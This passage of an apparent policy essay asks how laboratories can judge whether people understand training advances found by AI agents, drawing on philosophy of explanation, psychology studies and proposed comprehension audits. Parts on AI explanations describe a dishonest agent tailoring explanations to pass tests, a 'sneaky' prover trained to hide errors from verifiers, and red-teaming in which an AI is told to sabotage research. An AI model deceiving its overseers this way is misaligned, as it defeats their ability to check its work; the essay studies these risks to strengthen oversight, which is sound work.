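The easiest advance to explain may be one whose workings nobody understands, such as the matrix routine that a proof checker has confirmed. The team only has to state what the checker proved and what it didn't, such as the routine's speed on other chips. Mathematicians would want more. Heidari and Mohseni say that someone who checks a machine-made proof line by line may learn that a theorem holds without learning why, and that the work of understanding it starts only then. But a company wants the routine for its output, and the old routine, which people do understand, already defines the correct output.

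Mathematicians have accepted something similar. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could survey. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the proof won acceptance partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. A team that wrote the specification for the new routine and understands the checker is in a comparable position.

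A tuned number such as the 1.3 looks harder to explain than it is, because people tend to ask why it is 1.3 and not 1.25. If 1.3 is the best multiplier and the error follows a parabola around it, as in the earlier example, using 1.25 would lose only about 3 per cent of the gain, so either would do. Two more useful questions are why the early layers need longer steps at all and whether the best multiplier changes as models grow. Even if the team can't fully answer these, it should be able to show the error curve around the number and say how the agent searched for it.

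A data mixture has many such numbers. An agent might set the shares of forty sources of text, and leaving out each source in turn would take forty more training runs. Unlike the 1.3, a source of text has contents that people can read. A team that doesn't know why a mixture with 7 per cent legal documents works better than one with 5 per cent can still find out what the documents contain, and the contents are more likely than the exact percentage to affect how the model behaves. So a sensible rule would require teams to explain more about the contents than about the shares.

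Ablations are less informative for a new architecture. Its parts depend on each other, so the model may not train if someone removes one, which shows that the part is necessary but not what it does. Much of what engineers know about step sizes and healthy error curves also comes from the old architecture and may no longer apply. And they can't remove the new design after training, because the weights only work in the layout they were trained in. Among efficiency improvements, new architectures therefore have the strongest case for requiring an explanation of the mechanism.

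The most awkward case is a component that is itself a neural network. Suppose the agent replaces the optimiser's formula with a small network trained to read the recent slopes and output the next step. The team can describe how the agent trained and tested this network, but there is no formula to reason about. The exemption that Bodkin and colleagues make for model internals could encourage teams to replace code with networks to avoid having to explain it. A rule could prevent this by applying the standard for code to any network that does the job of code. If the team can't meet that standard, it could at least limit what the network can do, for instance by capping each step at twice the usual length. People would then understand how bad any single step could be, but not the combined effect of many slightly bad steps.

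### Twenty changes at once

Companies rarely adopt advances one at a time. A new training recipe might contain 20 changes, and the number of pairs among $n$ changes is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which for 20 changes is 190. Someone could give a correct explanation of every change and still not know what the recipe will do.

For example, the multiplier of 1.3 had brought the badly set step size to $1.04\,\eta^*$. Suppose another agent, working separately, finds a different change that also lengthens the steps by 30 per cent and helps for the same reason. If the team explains both changes correctly and adopts both, the step size rises to $1.35\,\eta^*$ and the excess error to $0.12c$, three times its original value.

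A test of that pair would expose the problem, but testing every pair would take 190 tests, and there are another 1,140 groups of three. The team would more likely test the whole recipe and then remove each change in turn, which takes only 20 runs. This can mislead people when two changes do the same job. If either one alone keeps training stable, removing just one makes no difference, so both look useless. A team that then dropped both to simplify the recipe would make training unstable.

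If the team knows that five of the twenty changes affect the step size, it can start with the ten pairs that those five form. So even if a description would be enough for each change alone, adopting them together seems to require at least a rough idea of the mechanisms. Bodkin and colleagues allow for this, because a contribution can consist of hundreds of separate edits and their auditors could question a team about the whole recipe. A rule that let the team choose the unit to be explained would be easier to satisfy, because the team could split the recipe into pieces that are each trivial to explain.

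### Explanation as answering "what if"

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, but James Woodward's (1997) account suits this problem well. On his account, an explanation lets people work out how a result would have changed if the conditions had been different, as well as showing that the result was to be expected.

In a later paper, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with a formula for the height $Y$ of a plant that gets an amount of water $X_1$ and an amount of fertiliser $X_2$:

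$$Y = a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2 + U$$

The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how much each ingredient matters, and $U$ stands for everything unknown. The formula is far from a law of nature, since it fails if someone gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day. But Hitchcock and Woodward count it as an explanation, though a shallow one, if a bit more water would have made the plant taller by about the amount the formula gives. A theory of how plants grow would be deeper because it would still hold in conditions where the formula fails.

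They describe several ways for an explanation to become deeper. The most important is to turn something people had treated as background into a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the Earth's surface, but Newton's laws also work on Mars because they include the planet's mass and radius. Model size is likewise in the background of the weekend's experiments, because all the models were small. The researcher needs an explanation that includes size as a variable.

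An ablation deliberately changes one condition, so on this account it provides a real explanation, but only over the range of values tested. Hitchcock and Woodward also require an explanation to hold for small changes around the actual values. They compare a formula that is right only at scattered points to a broken watch. If an agent reports a gain at 1.3 that vanishes at 1.29 and 1.31, nobody should accept an explanation based on what the early layers need.

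*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into something people could score. It treats understanding as an ability that someone can demonstrate, rather than a feeling. At the lowest level, people can answer what-questions, which only require looking up or remembering facts. At the next level they can answer why-questions, and at the top they can say what would happen if things were different. Some top-level questions are about changing a number inside the system, such as the stiffness of a spring, and others are about something from outside, such as the spring breaking. For an optimiser, the equivalents might be a slightly longer step and the loss of half the machines partway through a run.

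In a laboratory, the answers should count only if people give them before running the experiment, because anyone with enough computers can find out what a small model does under almost any condition without knowing why. Barman and colleagues also want to measure people who work with the help of a model. That is reasonable for their purpose but would defeat a comprehension rule, because a researcher would score very well by passing every question to the agent that made the change.

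They admit it is hard to say how much understanding is enough, particularly where people disagree about the criteria. They expect the threshold to depend on the context, which for an advance would mostly be what the company plans to do with it.

### A saving of 4 per cent at four levels

Suppose an agent changes how an optimiser averages past slopes. The laboratory's version averages the last 10 steps. The agent's version averages the last 20 steps during the final third of training, and the test models reach the same error with 4 per cent less computing. The team could know more or less about this change:

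| Level | What the team knows | A question it can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The score | How much more would the test runs have cost without the change? |
| 2 | What changed and what the ablations show | What if the average covered 15 steps, or started earlier? |
| 3 | A mechanism that predicts new cases | Would larger batches make the saving bigger or smaller? |
| 4 | A general theory | How many steps should the average cover at any batch size? |

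At the first level, the team is like a doctor whose only evidence about a drug is a good clinical trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works.

At the second level, the description standard, the team has the equivalent of the plant formula. It knows that averaging 15 or 25 steps saves a little over 3 per cent, that the longer average does nothing if it starts at the beginning of training, and that the saving disappears when the steps are too long. If the big run were like the test runs in every way that matters, the team wouldn't need anything more.

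At the third level, the team can explain why a longer average helps late in training. The optimiser measures each slope on one batch of text, so the measurement is the true slope plus some noise. Late in training the true slopes are small and change slowly, so the noise dominates and a longer average removes more of it. Early in training the slopes change quickly, so a long average is out of date. Measurements from larger batches are less noisy, so the saving should shrink as the batches grow. If the team writes down this prediction and a new experiment confirms it, the team has met the mechanism standard.

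At the fourth level, it can calculate the answer. If a batch contains $B$ examples, averaging $k$ steps leaves noise with a variance of about $\sigma^2/(Bk)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise from a single example. The average is also about $k/2$ steps out of date. If the slope drifts by $d$ per step, the total squared error is roughly

$$E(k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{Bk} + \frac{d^2k^2}{4}$$

and it is smallest when

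$$k^* = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{B d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose 20 steps was the best choice in the test runs, and the big run uses batches eight times as large. The best choice is then 10 steps, which the laboratory was already using. Averaging 20 steps would make the squared error in the slopes two-thirds larger than it would be with the optimiser unchanged. A team that knew the mechanism but not the theory would expect a smaller saving and might adopt the change anyway, without realising that it would do harm.

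The example probably makes theory look more useful than it would be in real training. The formula assumes that the noise and the drift are the same in the big run, and someone would have to measure them. Hitchcock and Woodward also warn that in biology and the social sciences, simple patterns fitted to the data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. A team with the formula would still need its ablations. Neither standard requires the fourth level, and requiring it would probably stop most research.

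The mechanism standard also leaves open how much detail is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute among philosophers over a famous model of how nerve cells fire. The model gives a role to channels in the cell's membrane that open and close, but leaves out the molecules that open and close them. For that reason, the philosopher Carl Craver regards it as only a sketch of a mechanism, while his critics reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. A laboratory can take a practical approach and ask for more detail only when it might change the answer to a question about the planned use. For example, the team doesn't need to know why text produces noisy slopes unless it is about to change the text.

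This suggests a way to write the rule without arguing over the word "why". The team would list how the big run differs from the tests, such as in size, length, batches and data, and predict how each difference would affect the gain. A description would be enough for differences that staged tests have already covered. For the rest, the team would need to provide a mechanism or run more tests.

### Who has to understand

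The simplest arrangement is to have one named person who can explain the advance, so that everyone knows whom to ask. Heidari and Mohseni want a named researcher to answer for each question and conclusion, to give reasons for endorsing it and to have real authority to reject what an AI proposes. But Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one person to answer for every part of a large collaboration. That person could also leave. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could let a few people make decisions about dangerous capabilities with hardly any checks on them, and a rule that one person can satisfy would not reduce that risk.

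Dividing the knowledge among a team is more realistic, but it can fail even when everyone understands their own part. One researcher may know that the 4 per cent saving depends on noise, while an engineer knows that the big run will use much larger batches. Unless they share this information, nobody knows that the change will do harm. The problem is worse when changes are bundled. If four people each understand a different five of the twenty changes, nobody understands both changes in 150 of the 190 possible pairs. Heidari and Mohseni cite a related warning from the philosopher Boyd that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. A rule that lets a team share the work should therefore make someone responsible for how the parts fit together.

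Outsiders would be a better check on a team that has convinced itself of a wrong explanation. Heidari and Mohseni want the scientific community, not only the authors, to be able to explain and contest a finding. A company would have to publish its best optimisers to meet that standard, and it has obvious commercial reasons not to. Auditors bound by confidentiality could do some of the checking instead. But outsiders can't replace the team, because they won't be there when the error jumps six weeks into the run.

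Nobody understands everything they use. Few physicists, for example, can derive the results that their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni argue that when people gave up such tasks in the past, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others could question. By that reasoning, a laboratory can use a chip maker's routine that none of its staff can explain, as long as somebody at the chip maker can. When an AI finds an advance, there may be nobody who can explain it.

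### Explanations that may exceed human capacity

A more lenient rule might accept an advance if some expert could understand it in principle, even if nobody does yet, but almost anything would pass. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that someone could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements, and people could read every line without understanding the network. Nobody could know whether the supposed explanation was correct, either, until somebody had followed it.

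His main argument is that for some advances no such expert could exist. He claims that some decisions made by advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that no human being will be able to understand some completely accurate explanations. For the first claim, he treats explaining as a kind of compression, since an explanation is useful only if it is simpler than the system it explains. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. His example is a network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision.

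He bases the second claim on the limits of human intelligence and memory. He suggests that no human could understand a concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high, and that the practical limit may be much lower. There is little reason to trust the number, but some limit plausibly exists.

The argument is weaker against a comprehension rule than it first appears. Yampolskiy requires an explanation to be completely accurate, a test that the plant formula and most of science would fail. The researcher needs to know whether the optimiser will still help when the batches are larger, and she can know that without accounting for every weight in the model. The counting argument proves only that some strings can't be shortened. A change that helps many different models is probably not like a random string, because it presumably exploits something they have in common.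 Yampolskiy concentrates on superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains and grants that simpler systems are explainable. His argument is strongest for the optimiser that is itself a network, where the mortgage example applies almost directly.

If an AI understood an advance better than the people responsible for it, it could try to teach them. Barman and colleagues propose measuring this by testing the student before and after the teaching, with different questions on the same material. Yampolskiy raises the possibility that an advanced AI would instead tell a believable lie suited to the listener's abilities. The what-if questions offer some protection, because an examiner can check many of the answers by experiment instead of relying on the AI.

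Yampolskiy also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He thinks developers should discourage this, because the AI would no longer make the best decisions, which could itself be unsafe. A comprehension rule would deliberately impose the same restriction. If the rule made a laboratory forgo a 4 per cent saving, the laboratory would pay somewhat more for computing. A strict rule would also exclude an unexplained method that made models reliably more honest, which would be a much greater loss.

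## How can anyone tell whether a person understands an advance?

Psychologists have known for more than twenty years that people are bad at judging their own understanding. The easiest way to apply a comprehension rule would be to ask the researcher whether she understands the new optimiser and take her word for it, but she might sincerely say yes and be wrong.

### People overrate what they can explain

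The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, then rated themselves again.

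The ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation according to a later calculation from two of the studies. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that the first ratings had averaged only around the middle of the scale. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. So people misjudge their own knowledge most when it is the kind a mechanism standard requires.

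Expertise may not stop an AI researcher from overestimating how well she understands an optimiser. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of training, such as thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, though not everyday topics. They also cite evidence that people overrate their knowledge more when they think others in their community understand the subject. In a large laboratory, everyone could easily assume that a colleague knows why the multiplier is 1.3.

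Newer studies support the basic effect. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. What makes the illusion worse is less clear. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that it was larger for topics people feel they ought to know about, but their 2024 experiment with 255 students did not reproduce this result. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. So if the researcher becomes less sure of herself after trying to explain the optimiser, some of that change may be general humility, and her new rating is still not a good measure of what she knows.

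She may also be answering a different question from the one the laboratory asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who has used an optimiser for months knows which settings work, and that can feel like knowing why they work. Easy access to answers probably adds to the problem. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may overestimate their understanding partly because they believe they already "know" whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

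### Explanations can make people agree with mistakes

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Most groups saw an AI's recommended answer and how confident the AI was, and some of those groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommendation, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

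In earlier studies that reported that explanations improved decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI did about as well as an unaided person. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw explanations reached 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

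Two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. When the AI was right, explanations often made people more accurate because they led people to agree with it more. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but about 5 per cent more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there and learned to ignore it.

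The logic questions are the closest to the optimiser case. No available software could explain them well, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations, including an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone as the arguments for the correct ones. Some people who would otherwise have answered correctly chose a wrong answer after reading a well-written argument for it. However, they were crowd workers who spent about a minute on each question, and a researcher with a month should do better.

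A more recent review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, covered 20 papers on explanations. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, while others found no improvement in trust. Showing several kinds of explanation at once could also increase mental effort. More trust is only good if the AI is right. A company that let people approve an advance after reading a convincing explanation might approve more bad changes than it does now, so it also has to test whether those people understand the advance.

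### Questions, rebuilding and planted errors

The most familiar test is an oral examination. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors ask open questions, have researchers answer without AI help, and depart from the agenda to follow up anything that sounds rehearsed. For example, a researcher might have memorised a sentence saying that the early layers need longer steps because their slopes are small. If the examiner asks whether the multiplier should then change in a model with twice as many layers, someone who knows only that sentence will probably get stuck.

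A fluent person can still pass an oral examination without understanding the advance, because the examiner often doesn't know the right answers either. If both learned about the optimiser from the same write-up by the agent, they will agree even where the write-up is wrong. Oral questions seem good at exposing people who know very little, but much worse at exposing people who can defend a mistaken theory with some skill. Bodkin and colleagues say auditors should not grade fluency or confidence, but these are hard to ignore in a conversation.

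A second test is to have someone rebuild the method from the explanation alone. For example, the earlier change lengthens the optimiser's average from 10 slopes to 20 late in training and saves 4 per cent. The researcher writes an explanation of it, and a colleague who has never seen the code implements the change from that explanation. If the colleague gets the 4 per cent too, the explanation contains what the saving depends on. If the researcher forgot to say that the longer average starts late, the saving will disappear. Because 4 per cent is small, the colleague may need several runs to tell whether the saving is there.

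A recipe such as "average 20 steps in the last third" lets anyone reproduce the saving without knowing why it occurs. The colleague may also fill gaps in the explanation from experience, or ask an agent to do it. Rebuilding the method is therefore a good test of the description standard but shows little about whether anyone understands the mechanism. The test becomes more demanding if the colleague has to adapt the method to a run with batches eight times larger. The recipe would still give 20 steps, whereas an explanation based on noisy slopes should lead the colleague to use fewer.

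The third test is to plant an error. The examiner might alter the write-up to claim that the saving grows with larger batches. A researcher who remembers that large batches leave less noise to remove should notice the error. But she could also find it by comparing the text with an old copy, or by objecting to everything. If one of 20 statements is false and she flags five at random, she will include the false one a quarter of the time. So the examiner needs to count false alarms and use some write-ups with no error.

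The errors should also be in the reasoning, since a good programmer can spot a misplaced bracket in code she doesn't understand. The person being tested also has to work without AI. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. That is a reason to use such criticisms in ordinary review, but a test that allowed them would measure the AI instead of the person.

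Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to subvert its research and checks whether its oversight detects this. Bodkin and colleagues note that the proposal emphasises automated oversight more than people's understanding. A company could run the same exercise with automated oversight switched off, though it would have to be very sure it could undo the sabotage.

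### Predicting experiments nobody has run

In the fourth test, the researcher predicts the results of new experiments. A great advantage is that the examiner doesn't have to know the answer, because the predictions can be checked against the results. The test resembles forward simulation, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 for testing explanations of AI models. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) summarises forward simulation as having a person predict a model's output for a given input. Here the researcher would predict what happens to an optimiser under given conditions.

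Researchers who have used forward simulation found that people can pass it too easily. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that many explanations reveal the output, so the test should use cases that the explanations did not cover. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a software agent that was given explanations from LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple formula. After 16 training examples the agent predicted the model's output correctly 94 per cent of the time, and after 100 it was always right. The explanations included the simple formula's own prediction, so the agent needed very little understanding. Similarly, if the write-up for the optimiser contains a curve of the saving at 15, 20 and 25 steps, a reader can use the curve to answer a question about 22 steps without understanding much.

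Suppose the examiner avoids this and sets ten yes-or-no questions on the longer average. Will the saving shrink if the batches double in size? Will averaging 40 steps do worse than the old 10? Someone tossing a coin has 1,024 equally likely sets of answers. One of them is completely right and ten have a single mistake, so the chance of getting nine or more right is

$$\frac{1+10}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

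That makes nine out of ten look like excellent evidence. But nobody in the laboratory would be tossing coins. An expert who knows what changed but has seen no explanation of it might get 80 per cent of such questions right from general experience. Her chance of nine or more is

$$10\,(0.8)^9(0.2) + (0.8)^{10} \approx 38\%$$

Someone who understands the change and is right 95 per cent of the time would pass about 91 per cent of the time, only about 2.4 times as often as the expert with no explanation, who would pass 38 per cent of the time. If most proposed extensions of a method fail, and "no gain" tends to be the correct answer to eight questions in ten, a person who always predicts no gain has the same chance of passing as that expert.

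The 1.1 per cent figure also holds only if the questions are independent. If all ten depend on whether noise is the reason for the saving, a person who guesses that one point has a 50 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

A fair test therefore compares the researcher with several experts of similar experience who get the same questions and a description of the change, but no explanation. The examiner can drop questions that all the experts answer correctly, since they don't help in judging the researcher's understanding. On questions where the experts do no better than chance, a score of nine out of ten is impressive again, as long as the questions don't all depend on the same fact. The experts may also do as well as the researcher on every sensible question anyone can think of. In that case her explanation adds nothing measurable, but the laboratory has less to worry about, because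 it already employs people who can tell where the change will fail.

Yes-or-no answers throw away how sure she was, and a laboratory needs to know that before an expensive run. She can state a probability for each question instead, and the examiner can grade the probabilities with the Brier score:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability she gave to "yes" on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. She also has no reason to exaggerate. If she believes the chance of a yes is $q$ and states $p$, her expected penalty is

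$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The table gives scores for some invented results on ten questions.

| Person | Probability given to the favoured answer | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who is fairly sure | 90% | 9 | 0.09 |
| Researcher who hedges | 60% | 9 | 0.18 |
| Expert without the explanation | 80% | 8 | 0.16 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | any number | 0.25 |

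The hedging researcher got more answers right than the expert but has a worse score because she gives 60 per cent to things that happen 90 per cent of the time, so her advice is of little use to the people planning the big run. The table also shows that ten questions don't prove much. If the confident researcher had missed one more, her score would have been 0.17, slightly worse than the expert's. A laboratory would want perhaps forty questions, or a record of each researcher's predictions over several advances.

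Asking for more predictions won't show whether a person can explain an advance, which a comprehension rule requires. An engineer with twenty years of experience might forecast very well and be unable to say why. Success on a stand-in task may also not carry over to the real decision. Bansal and colleagues warn that testing whether people can guess a model's output can give misleading results about whether they make better decisions with it. A sensible examiner would probably start with predictions, then ask the researcher for the reasons behind them, and spend most of the conversation on the ones she got wrong. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends much the same habits to scientists in general. He argues that preregistration, in which researchers record their plans or predictions before seeing the results, and formal modelling are good ways for scientists to find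 out that they understand less than they thought.

### Explanations written by the AI that made the discovery

The researcher will often have learned about the change from the agent that found it. The agent's explanation might be true, like the account of the longer average in terms of noisy slopes. It might be a simplification, for example that longer averages are steadier. This is correct and harmless if the big run is like the test runs, but it leaves out the batch size, which would make the change do harm. Or the explanation might be plausible but false, for example that the text late in training is more varied, so the optimiser has to look at more of it. Only someone who thought of shuffling the text and retraining would find out that this was wrong.

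The agent can produce the last kind without lying. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* lists unfaithful explanations, which misdescribe how a model reached its answer, as a known problem in the field. This kind of faithfulness matters less than usual for a comprehension rule, because the researcher needs to know why the optimiser works, and the agent could explain that correctly even if it were wrong about its own reasoning.

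Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

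Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models in a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A large model, the prover, was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trained on the latest attempts to fool it. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became easier for people to check, until they were as easy to check as the original model's. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it had from training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

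The game also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes. People became worse at spotting this sneaky prover's errors as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues say this part was a pilot study with possible design flaws.

A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size worked well, but one of the same size did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. That is a reason to worry about the arrangement roon describes, in which one copy of a model explains or checks the work of another.

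The tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a weaker model can check it, keeping the solver's answer whether or not it is correct. On a set of school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A model trained with a version of the original game was right only 22.3 per cent of the time, though Kim and Lee say it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of the gap.

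This arrangement is attractive to a laboratory because the research agent could look for optimisers in whatever way works best and a second model would write the explanation, so the rule would not make the search worse. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed only that the text became shorter and more structured. Both experiments also used problems with known answers, whereas the closest thing to a known answer for an optimiser is the result of the big run, which comes too late.

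Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify that a solution is correct, from an account of how the model reasoned. A comprehension rule requires something different from both, because the researcher could verify the agent's experiments line by line and still not know whether the saving will hold for larger batches. Legible work would make the description standard easier to meet, but it would help the researcher understand the mechanism only if the agent had found it and included it.

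### When a person taught by an AI understands

Knowledge that a researcher got from an AI should still count as understanding. Most people learned what they know about optimisers from a book or a colleague, and nobody asks them to rediscover it. But the researcher should be able to use the knowledge without the agent's help, so she should take the tests without it. She should preferably take them some days after her last session with the agent, so that she can't rely on phrases she has just read.

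Someone other than the agent should choose the experiments whose results she has to predict, and should pick ones the agent has not discussed with her. If she then does clearly better than comparable experts who saw only the description, and her reasons hold up under follow-up questions, the laboratory should count her as understanding the advance, even if she could never have found it herself.

Testing predictions by experiment also works when an honest student has a bad teacher. Suppose she learns the false story about varied text perfectly. She might well pass the oral examination and the rebuilding test, but she would predict that shuffling the text changes the saving, and the experiment would show that it doesn't. The laboratory would then be right to hold the change back, even though she had done everything asked of her, because nobody there would know why the change works.

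A dishonest agent is a harder problem. If it knew about the tests, it could give her an explanation that is correct in every experiment cheap enough to run but omits something that happens only in very large models. She would pass all four tests, and deserve to, because she does understand the change within the range of those experiments. The laboratory should credit her with understanding only within that range. Before the big run, it would still need the staged tests on larger models that it would have used without her explanation.

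## How would audits of human understanding work inside a laboratory?

Testing whether one researcher understands one optimiser could take forty prediction questions, a group of comparison experts and several new experiments. A company that runs thousands of agents can't do that for every change the agents propose. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose take much less work, because auditors question only a small number of teams, for about ninety minutes each.

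### The optimiser's audit, step by step

Suppose a company that has let in outside auditors plans to use the optimiser with the 1.3 multiplier in its big training run. The auditors must be as well qualified as experts in the field. Before they audit, they learn the company's architecture, methods and standards, much as a new researcher would, and they keep their access to its source code and documents afterwards. New auditors rotate in so that a team doesn't always face the same people.

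They then follow the research as it happens. They get alerts about upcoming training runs and releases, and they can see code changes, experiments and how the company allocates computing power. They also look for signs that people have stopped paying attention. Bodkin and colleagues suggest tracking how precisely people specify what they want from agents, how much they probe and correct them, how long they inspect the output, how accurate the documentation is, and how people review the code. Much of this information would come from logs of researchers' conversations with their agents. Most of these measures are untried, and Bodkin and colleagues treat them only as hints about where to look.

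The auditors can do only a limited number of audits and have wide discretion in choosing them. They might choose the optimiser because the big run depends on it, because the team is merging far more code than it used to, or because it came up in a random draw. Some of the choices should be random, because if auditors looked only at suspicious cases, nobody could work out from the results how common failures are across the company.

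The auditors read the team's code, results and decision records before the team knows about the audit. They may use AI to navigate the material, but they have to learn it well enough to run the meeting and defend their own opinions. Unless the case came from the random draw, they can drop it at this stage if the records show that people were engaged or if the risk seems low. If they drop it, they write a screening report, in which they can't demand any changes.

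Once the auditors decide to go ahead, they notify the team's organisation, which proposes who should attend. The auditors compare the names with the history of the work and can call in others. The meeting must happen before people have time to fill the gaps in their knowledge, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify the number of days. If the team misses the deadline, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess" and the optimiser stays on hold until the meeting takes place.

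At the meeting, the researcher and her colleagues may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They explain what the optimiser does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after approving the change, because the auditors grade what the team understood at the time. If the person who ran the ablations has left, the auditors check the records to confirm that she was responsible for them. Colleagues who keep building on her work get a limited time to learn what she knew, about two months for an important system.

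### How deep the questions go

Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of understanding. The last column of the table applies them to the optimiser.

| Tier | What it covers | What the team would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | What the sign rule and the multiplier do, how the code handles unusual cases, why the team kept this variant |
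| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | That most of the gain came from the multiplier, and that the agent tried it only on small models |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of model behaviour | Nothing beyond what people in the industry generally know |

The lowest tier matters most for a comprehension rule because it exempts the team from explaining why early layers learn better with longer steps. The audits therefore enforce the description standard but little of the mechanism standard.

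The grading rubrics leave a little more doubt. The software rubric includes the question of why the code works, which could mean why it computes the intended step or why that step improves training. A team also fails on design if it can't justify important "optimization approaches". "It beat three hundred other variants" is a justification of a kind, and the rubric doesn't rule it out. Two competent auditors could therefore grade the same answer about the 1.3 differently.

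The exemption also depends on a level of knowledge that could fall. If researchers at every laboratory let agents think about step sizes for them, the understanding of deep learning that "prevails in the industry" will decline, and the lowest tier will require less each year. The other two tiers don't have this problem, because their standard is based on the team's own code and results.

### What a second question can reveal

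Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which they generated with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and then edited. The first audit examines the software that ranks training runs and passes the best one to other teams. The auditors chose it because the team was merging three times as much code as before, while review comments per line had fallen.

The team lead can describe how the software works from end to end and explain why it combines accuracy, a set of regression tests and a safety-filter score into a single number: with separate thresholds, too many batches of runs got stuck. He says just as confidently that the software leaves out runs that stop early. But when the auditor asks to see where in the code that happens, a colleague opens the file and finds that the software fills in missing scores, which keeps incomplete runs in the ranking. A run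 that stopped before the safety filter tested it could therefore rank first with a filled-in safety score.

His first answer would have looked fine on a written questionnaire to anyone who hadn't read the code, because he was describing what the software ought to do. People who have delegated writing a program can often do that very well. The team passes on design but fails on software, which is enough to fail the audit. It has to find out whether an incomplete run ever got through, fix the scoring and show that it now understands the code.

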